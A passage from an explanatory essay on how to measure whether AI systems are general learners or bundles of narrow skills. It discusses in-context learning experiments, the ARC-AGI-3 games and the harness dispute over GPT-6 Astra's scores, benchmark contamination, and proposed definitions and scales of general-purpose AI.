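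Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The stored list gives lower error on the training tasks, but it is more complicated because it has to include every task. Networks tend to learn simple solutions first. In slightly simplified notation, the odds that the network prefers the stored list are:

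log(odds) = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the amount of training so far. Δ*L* is how much lower the stored list's error is than the general method's on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is how much more complicated the list is. *γ* and *α* are constants, with *α* between 0 and 1. At the start of training *N* is small, so Δ*K* dominates and the network uses the general method. The first term increases with *N* until it is as large as Δ*K*.

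The switch back to memorising comes when the two terms are equal, at *N* = (Δ*K* ÷ *γ*Δ*L*)^(1/(1−*α*)). Adding training tasks makes the list longer, which raises Δ*K*, and reduces the list's advantage, which lowers Δ*L*. If a larger set of tasks doubled Δ*K* and halved Δ*L*, and *α* were 0.5, the switch would take 16 times as much training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. With three constants fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs, their formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs in the regression experiments.

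Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns the general method will keep it with more training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their threshold more training only brings the network closer to the general method, and the threshold did not change when they trained small networks for four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so a network that seems stable may need much longer to switch. They add that the switch could never happen if there are so many tasks that the two methods give nearly the same predictions. Turnbull and Simon also expect the network to memorise in the end. They explain that the memorising solution is a sum of simple and complicated terms, and the general method is roughly the simple terms alone. A network generalises while it has learned only the simple terms, which they describe as "really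 just underfitting the memorizing solution".

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, think that a network can run out of capacity. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences generated by ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one, as in a crude weather model where rain follows rain 60% of the time. The general strategy is to count what followed the present state earlier in the sequence. The memorising strategy is to work out which training chain produced the sequence and recall its probabilities.

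| Number of training chains | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorised the chains without ever learning the full general strategy |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learned the general strategy, then replaced it with memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Should keep the general strategy indefinitely, if the estimate is right |

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general strategy lasted and found that the time grew roughly as 1 ÷ (7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains. By that formula, the strategy lasts 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. They suspect that the limit depends on how many chains the network can encode.

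A limit of this kind would rise with the size of the network. Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer bigger raised its threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. But Kirsch and colleagues saw general learning only in large enough networks. These findings are compatible if a network needs some minimum size to carry out the general method and capacity beyond that makes memorising easier. Commercial models are far larger than any network in these experiments, but they train on far more varied material, and nobody has shown whether size or variety has the stronger effect.

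Chance also affects whether a network learns the general strategy. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different random starting points, on 94 chains each. Some learned the strategy early, and others had not learned it after 50,000 training steps. Their data were equally broad, so a regulator could not have predicted from breadth alone which networks would learn it.

Developers may be able to keep in-context learning from fading. In the image-labelling experiments of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), it persisted when the item in the question also appeared among the examples in the prompt.

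If nothing prevents it, a company could keep training its system on the same 20 listed domains, raising all 20 scores while the system became worse at learning a new one. The domain count would stay at 20. A test on held-out domains would reveal the decline, but only if the regulator repeated it after further training.

### Broad training can produce a general learner

The experiments support the broad-training doubt, since networks with 32 tasks and with 32,768 can both do well on tasks from their training.

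Kirsch and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues got general learners by training the same kind of network, with the same method, on more tasks. These results count against the common argument that a system trained on so much must be relying on stored answers. Systems B and C may therefore be less different than their descriptions suggest. C's ability to learn chess from a few pages may come from the breadth of its other 12 domains, and B, with 20, might do at least as well on a new one. To find out, someone would have to give B a domain that its data had left out.

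A regulator can't use the thresholds in these experiments to decide whether 20 domains is enough, because the thresholds are numbers of tasks and a domain can contain any number of tasks. A developer might train a model on a million different legal problems or on a thousand versions of the same one, and either would count as one domain. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide language models' training text into tasks.

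Calling these networks "general" also needs care, because every task in the regression experiments has the same form, a weighted sum of the inputs, and the networks that learned new tasks only learned new weights. On Chollet's scale, this is closer to local than to broad generalisation. Kirsch and colleagues' networks generalised further, from digits to clothing, but had nearly reached their limit on colour photographs, where they scored 19%.

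### Looking inside the network

When nobody can supply a task that is certainly new, an inspector could look at how the network produces its answers. Gibson and colleagues tried this on their small transformer. They recorded the signal passing along each connection between the network's main parts, replaced one signal at a time with its average value, and measured how much the predictions changed. The researchers called the connections that mattered a *circuit*, and found a different one for each strategy.

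In the circuit for the general strategy, the first layer marks each state with the one before it. The second layer looks for earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. Researchers call this arrangement an *induction head*. It works on any chain because it uses only information from the prompt.

In the memorising circuit, the second layer averages information from the whole sequence into one set of numbers that identifies the chain. The last part of the network uses these numbers to retrieve the chain's probabilities. To check this, Gibson and colleagues gave the network a sequence from one training chain but replaced these numbers with those it had formed for another. The network's predictions then followed the second chain.

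This can distinguish a network that recognises familiar tasks from one that learns new ones, even if their scores on familiar tasks are equal. The two circuits also compete during training. The network needed about twice as many chains before it generalised when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, and about ten times as many when they told part of the network which chain each sequence came from. Labelling the task seems to make memorising easier, so a developer that labels its training data by domain might get a weaker learner. The experiments used only Markov chains, though.

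Inspecting a network's circuits can also be ambiguous, even in a network this small. Gibson and colleagues showed that, with the right dimensions, a circuit of the memorising type can also carry out the general strategy, so its layout alone isn't enough to determine which strategy a network uses. Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature models generalised without forming new circuits, so the absence of a learning circuit doesn't show that a model can't learn. An induction head that counts pairs of states would fail on sequences in which the next state depends on the previous two.

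A large language model is much harder to inspect. Gibson and colleagues studied a two-layer network that did one kind of task. They had a short list of possible strategies and could calculate what each would predict, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a complete list of strategies for a commercial model, and the model may use different ones for different questions. An inspector who traced how it answers 100 questions about leases would learn little about how it plays chess.

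If the inspector found one mechanism that the model uses for both law and chess, that would weaken the suspicion that the model is a bundle of separate parts, because the two skills would share a part. It would not show that the mechanism helps in a new domain, since a mechanism for recognising familiar tasks could also serve both subjects. If the inspector instead found dozens of narrow tricks behind the model's arithmetic, that would be good evidence that its arithmetic is a collection of special cases, but the model might still use a general method elsewhere. Gibson and colleagues' transformer used both strategies at different times in its training.

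## Tests of frontier models on unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or trace everything that happens inside it, but they can write new tasks and keep them secret until the test. Chollet began doing this in 2019 with his ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs a series of three tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest.

### From puzzles to games without instructions

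Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might colour every enclosed shape yellow. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

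In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly for years, even as developers trained them on more data. Scores rose once developers built models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

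ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and try not to copy existing games.

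They also check that the games differ. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This standard is fairly loose. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, two games would pass even if a 120-line program solved both, although their solutions have about 80 lines in common.

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 back. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games must be sent to the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. The official leaderboard ignores scores on public games because anyone can prepare for them. To show this, the foundation released software that, like a small version of Block's conversation machine,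 scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

Only the foundation can run the test it considers valid, because the hidden games are not available for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), an independent study of how AI agents work out unknown environments, had to use the public games instead.

### How the score compares machines with people

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI system on how many actions it takes compared with a person. If *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed for a level and *a* is the number the system took, its score for the level is (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a cap for systems that beat the person. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total.

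Suppose people need 20 actions for each of a game's five levels. A system finishes the first four in 40 actions each and never finishes the fifth. It gets 0.25 on each of the first four levels, so its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or about 17%. If it had played those four levels at human pace, it would have scored 67%.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%, apparently on the public games. A good player who never gets stuck would score 100%.

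This system doesn't penalize a model for reasoning longer between moves, or its owner for spending more on computing. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score accounts for experience with the new game but not for prior knowledge. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would therefore look like a fast learner.

In the months after release, scores hardly moved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Then they rose very quickly. The figures below are for hidden games under the foundation's own test conditions:

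| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

### One model with two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published a second score for it on the hidden games, 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that manages the model during the test.

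With the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps a record of the moves and any notes it writes to itself, but loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls *compaction*.

ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

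| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort and the Standard harness. With no effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may come from compaction. The table doesn't show the separate effects of compaction and keeping hidden reasoning, or why the Standard score is higher with no effort than with low effort.

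OpenAI had already complained about this in July. It examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that tests rarely measure a model alone, and that these settings match how people use Sol in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder reported the foundation's reply that it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

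Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, had listed memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require. If a model needs OpenAI's software to remember its plans, some of the tested ability is in the software. But the software preserves Astra's own reasoning, and the human players kept their memories too, so a test that wipes a player's plans after every move is not obviously a fairer comparison with people.

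Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the two runs used the same model but different systems. The Standard harness is also software around a model, so even 62.7% isn't a score for Astra alone. A rule with a pass mark of 80% for this domain would pass one system and fail the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right to conclude that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model, because ChatGPT is also an assembled system and developers who buy access to the model can switch on the same features.

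TNW's point about comparisons is better supported. Many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

A harness can contain knowledge of the test as well as memory. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The hand-written strategies worked on some unseen games and were useless on others. This resembles the result of Goddard and colleagues' experiments, in which networks could handle new tasks only inside the region they trained on.

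The foundation took the 97.1% as proof that models could read the games correctly and lacked only a strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the systems. The paper covers competition entries that must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, and a small model may misread a grid that a frontier model reads correctly.

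### What the foundation and OpenAI concluded

OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. It adds in a footnote that two settings were changed, but that neither specifically targets the benchmark.

ARC Prize agreed that Astra had met the standard. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

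It still declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of real life. The fifty-five games are also all one kind of task, played on small grids. In the held-out-domain calculation, testing on ten unfamiliar board games gave a regulator little more information than testing on one, so a regulator should treat ARC-AGI-3 as a single held-out domain with many questions.

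The low number of actions also doesn't reflect the cost. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's measure would count Astra as the more efficient learner on most levels, even though it cost far more per game than a human player.

### Whether a developer can buy a score on a test of learning

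Chollet designed ARC so that developers could not buy skill with data, since every puzzle is different and the scored ones are secret. By 2026 his own foundation believed that this defence had failed for the first two versions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could get around it:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is easy because a grid is either right or wrong.
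4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

A model trained on millions of puzzles has probably practised something similar to any secret test puzzle, even if none of the secret puzzles leaked. This is a version of Chollet's hashtable in which the developer stores ways of reasoning instead of answers.

Some evidence suggests that companies did this. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation sent it grids of plain digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those digits. Its training data clearly included ARC material. But ARC is a public benchmark that many people write about, so the model could have learned the colours without any deliberate training, and we can't tell from this test how much the material raised its score. The foundation leaves open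 whether the exposure was intentional.

Training on synthetic puzzles helps. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using synthetic puzzles and a model with only four billion parameters.

The same loop could work for games, since winning a level confirms that the solution is correct. For this reason, the foundation made its hidden games unlike the public ones. It also wants to exclude systems that have trained on lookalike games, but it can't see a company's training data, and OpenAI's footnote covers only the harness settings. Astra arrived about six months after the benchmark, so OpenAI had time to build practice games, but nobody outside the company can say whether it did.

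Astra's records contain some evidence that it did not rely on recall alone. ARC Prize found that it wrote its own shorthand for each game, listing the objects, their positions and the order of its planned moves. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote four small programs for the maze game, one each for finding paths, combat, patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Checking and correcting its own theory of a game takes more than looking up a stored answer, but Astra may have learned this routine by practising on similar games. The four programs are also an example of one model producing a bundle of narrow tools.

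### Fresh versions of familiar tests

Researchers call it *contamination* when test items or close copies appear in a model's training data. A contaminated test overstates what the model can do with new problems. Researchers can estimate the effect by writing a fresh version of the test and seeing how far the score falls.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have already read about these flaws, so it built a similar test using flaws from the previous three months.

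| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Both scores fell sharply, and Astra's score went from about 1.3 times Sol's to about seven times. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so a regulator can't conclude from the fall alone that most of Sol's original score came from familiarity with old material. Sol's score on the newer flaws is also uncertain. TNW, citing Fortune, says that it rose to 11.5% after publication, and OpenAI explained that the higher number came from a level of reasoning it doesn't sell. With that figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's.

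To separate familiarity from difficulty, a tester would need a model that had seen neither set. Suppose an older model, trained before anyone discovered any of the flaws, scored 30% on the old set and 12% on the new one. The new set would then be much harder for reasons unrelated to memory, and the tester could compare the newer models' drops in score with the older model's.

The ARC-AGI-3 figures have the same weakness. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones with the official harness, but the foundation made the hidden games harder on purpose.

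Companies that rank models now keep more of their questions secret. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an October 2026 article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reported on a new version of the Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. The new version contains a large share of secret tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Those models might have practised on the old questions, as supporters of the broad-training doubt could argue, but the new tasks are also deliberately ambiguous, and the models may just be worse at handling ambiguity.

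A task can also be new to a model because it appeared after the model's training data ended. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after that date. The training data could not have described this exact game, but the model had presumably read a lot about the original Slay the Spire. A release date can therefore show that a task is new to the model without showing that it is a new kind of task.

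### Training for one occupation after another

Developers now widen what their models can do with *training environments* as well as text from the internet. These environments are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a job and a program marks the result. One for bookkeeping might contain a folder of invoices and a ledger with mistakes. The model tries to correct the ledger, a checker compares its version with the right answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Another could do the same with hospital staff rosters. OpenAI says that Astra can carry out long workflows and produce finished documents and spreadsheets because it combines better use of computers with "targeted training for professional environments".

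The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models gain such skills one domain at a time. Current reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and a program can check answers exactly. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so companies will start where the returns are highest. Models look uneven because they still depend on task-specific training, though they now learn ways of reasoning for each task instead of answers. On this reading, a domain count mostly reflects where developers have spent money.

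The paper says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a domain, which seems too strong. A good chess player with no legal training would reason badly about a lease. But people do pick up the missing knowledge without anyone building them a course with a program to mark their answers, and this is probably the difference that matters.

The rival view is that practice in one job carries over to others. Checking a ledger against invoices is a bit like checking a contract against a list of requirements, and a model that learns to verify its work in one job may do so in others. The experiments on task diversity give a reason to expect this, since small networks went from memorising tasks to learning a general method once they had trained on enough of them. If that holds for occupations, the three-hundredth environment could help much less than the thirtieth,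 because the model could already do most new jobs without it.

Astra's scores give some support to each view. By OpenAI's own figures, it did much better than Sol on some tests of work, scoring 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench and 64.6% to 22.4% on a set of scientific computing tasks. But on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test, Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%. If one general ability had improved, one would expect more even gains, although tests also vary in how much room they leave for improvement.

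Artificial Analysis's independent results, which TNW summarises, fit the carry-over view less well. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the time, the same as the model it replaced. Its rating on long knowledge-work tasks rose by about 80 Elo points, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons with its predecessor, but its rating on a set of tasks weighted by economic value fell by about as much. It also got worse at banking support, scientific Python and reasoning over long texts. Yet its score on games designed to measure learning had just risen from 7.8% to 62.7%. So either the ability to learn small games doesn't help much with banking support, or the index and its tests reward knowledge that a model already has.

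None of these figures measures transfer directly, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways besides its professional training. To measure it directly, the developer would train two copies of a model, one with the bookkeeping environments and one without, and compare them on occupations for which neither copy had training environments. If the bookkeeping copy scored 30 points higher than the other on bookkeeping, 12 points higher on insurance claims and no higher on hospital rosters, its training would have transferred, but only to neighbouring work. A regulator could then expect the model to have abilities its developers didn't anticipate in insurance, but not in hospital rostering.

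### Learning that ends with the game

When Astra works out a game, it records what it learned in its notes and hidden reasoning, and its parameters don't change. The Standard harness keeps the notes for the length of that game. OpenAI's complaint about the official harness is good evidence of where the learning is stored, because Sol had to work out the game again at every move when that harness discarded its reasoning.

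The foundation's games test this short-term learning, and Astra is evidently very good at it. They don't test whether a model retains what it learned. A human player who attempts nine games in a session may get better at that kind of game, and may still remember the maze a month later. To test whether a model does the same, the foundation could run all 55 games in sequence, let the model save whatever information it chose, and see whether it needed fewer actions for the fiftieth game than for the fifth. It could also retest the model on an early game a week later.

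Some systems change their parameters during a test. Leading entries in the 2024 and 2025 competitions used *test-time training*, which briefly trains the model on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. The learning doesn't necessarily last, because a team can restore the original model before the next puzzle.

Companies are trying to make learning last by storing it outside the model. OpenAI says that each round of compacting the model's working record can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. In Codex, Astra can now keep notes that remain available after its working record fills up, and it can search the earlier record for things it didn't write down. If a law firm's copy of such a system had built up months of notes on marine insurance, it might pass tests in that domain while a new customer's copy, running the identical model, failed them. The domain count would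 then differ from customer to customer, and the firm's count would fall if someone deleted the notes.

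## Published breadth measures applied to real models

In a survey of European start-ups, 45% said their products met the European Union's draft definition of a general-purpose system, and another 13% weren't sure. Uuk and colleagues, who cite the survey, point out that the draft had no clear criteria for including or excluding a system. Researchers have tried to supply some, and we can test their proposals on systems A (the bundle), B (the broadly trained network) and C (the general learner).

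### Four approaches and one definition

Uuk and colleagues describe four ways to identify a general-purpose system:

- *Quantity* is the number of distinct tasks it can do. Moës's suggestion of at least ten tasks from an official list belongs here.
- *Performance* is how well it does them.
- *Adaptability* is how easily it learns a new task, either from a description or examples in the prompt or through further training.
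- *Emergence* means that new abilities appear as developers scale a system up. A model with a billion parameters may fail at a task that a model of the same design with 100 billion can do.

One published example of adaptability is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Users found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. A regulator who counted only the game's advertised purposes would have found one and missed these abilities.

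In 2022, Gutierrez and colleagues defined a general-purpose system as one that can do a range of distinct tasks, or that people can adapt to do them, "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". This definition combines the number of tasks with something like adaptability.

| | A: bundle | B: broadly trained network | C: general learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity (ten or more tasks) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
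| Performance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Adaptability | Fails | Unknown | Passes |
| Emergence | No sign of it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Definition by Gutierrez and colleagues | Fails | Depends on its developers' intentions | Passes |

To find out whether B and C show emergence, someone would have to train smaller versions of them and see which abilities those versions lacked. Uuk and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably predict emergence, and that a system may be general even if nobody has observed emergence in it.

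They would classify a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches. Under that rule, A qualifies on quantity alone, despite failing on adaptability. They add that the approaches work best together and that the rules should not cover narrow systems, but a test of adaptability can't exclude a bundle that passes a different test.

Gutierrez and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes A. Their paper, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, distinguishes the ability to do tasks a system was not trained for from generality "attained by bundling many fixed-purpose systems together". Of these proposals, only theirs directly addresses the doubt about whether a broad system is many narrow parts.

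It is harder to apply to B, because "intentionally" refers to the developers' state of mind. Suppose two companies train identical networks on identical data that includes thousands of chess games. One company collected the games because it wanted a chess player, while the other downloaded a large part of the internet, which happened to contain them. Only the second company could cite chess as a task for which it never intentionally trained its network, although the two networks would play the same moves.

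C's status could also depend on how its developers used the worked examples. Putting them in the prompt would adapt C to the eight extra domains, which the definition allows, but if the developers used them to adjust C's parameters, a critic could say they trained C specifically for those domains. The proposers suggest that measures of task performance could make their definition quantitative, but a regulator would still need the training records to know whether a task counts.

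### Levels of generality

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The framework rates performance and generality separately. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". This works like a domain count, except that it counts tasks.

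Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. By this standard, the general systems of 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso in the narrow category.

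A bundle's classification may depend on whether its programs are rated separately or together. Twenty programs like AlphaGo, each for a different domain, would be twenty narrow Virtuosos if a regulator rated them separately. If they shared one chat window, they might be rated as a single general Virtuoso, provided their domains included most of the tasks that matter.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a version of the grid whose general category covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". On a strict reading, a system that can't learn new skills isn't general. But the Competent level requires good performance on most tasks, not all of them, and learning new skills is a small part of the range. On this more lenient reading, a large enough bundle of narrow systems could fail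 every learning task and still count as a Competent general system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five degrees would put A, B and C on the same level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the work of Morris and colleagues, starts instead from a list of human cognitive abilities. It argues that existing measures do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines robustly with people.

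### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also start from human abilities, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure it across ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

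| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition comes with task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues maintain a website for it, which in August 2026 still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher in some areas. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player must work out a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra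 has since worked out the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions.

These domains differ in kind from law, chess and protein design. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, so A could pass all 20 domains on the regulator's list and earn few points here. Other choices of domains and weights are possible. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from a list of 16 human abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, whereas the generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability.

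A different bundle could score well by combining a speech recogniser, an image model, a mathematics program and so on, one for each ability. The scoring does not count the parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's parameters. Some of their tasks would reveal parts that work poorly together, because they draw on several abilities. Following a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory.

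Broad training helps too. Much of the general knowledge score depends on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. A system gets both science points if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology, which are all well-documented subjects with published past papers. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones. This would catch a system that had memorised the answers, but not B, which would know the subject because its training data covered it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly describes the breadth of the whole definition as "interdomain coverage rather than out-of-distribution generalization", meaning success in many known areas rather than in unfamiliar conditions.

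The score does include learning, though. Long-term memory storage covers learning new information over time, such as a balance sheet format that the user explained earlier in the week. On-the-spot reasoning includes four points for working out a rule from examples and one for adaptation. A system that failed all of these parts would lose 15 points and could still score 85.

Hendrycks and colleagues require all 100 points for AGI, but a regulator who set a lower threshold could count a system with a serious gap as AGI. With a threshold of 50, GPT-5 would have qualified with no points for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and none for storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

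*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. The usual remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, but a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, although GPT-5 was better in seven of the ten domains.

The total also depends on what a grader treats as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds for a missing ability, such as putting a whole week of material in the prompt because the model can't store it. Similarly, the notes Astra can keep in Codex might earn points for long-term storage without any change to the model.

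### A four-domain test for the EU

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide which models meet the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Its measure is the closest to the official test suite that Moës wanted. Outside experts working for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, wrote the paper, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

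They began with 14 cognitive abilities and kept the four that they considered most relevant, while accepting that others might choose differently:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations
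- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A model's score in each domain comes from the ADeLe scales. A language model with a detailed marking guide first rates more than 16,000 existing benchmark questions by how much of each ability they demand. The model under test then answers the questions. Its score for level 3 reasoning, for example, is the percentage it gets right among questions that demand level 3 reasoning and no more than level 3 of any other ability. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it gets 90% of the reasoning questions right at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning ability is 4.

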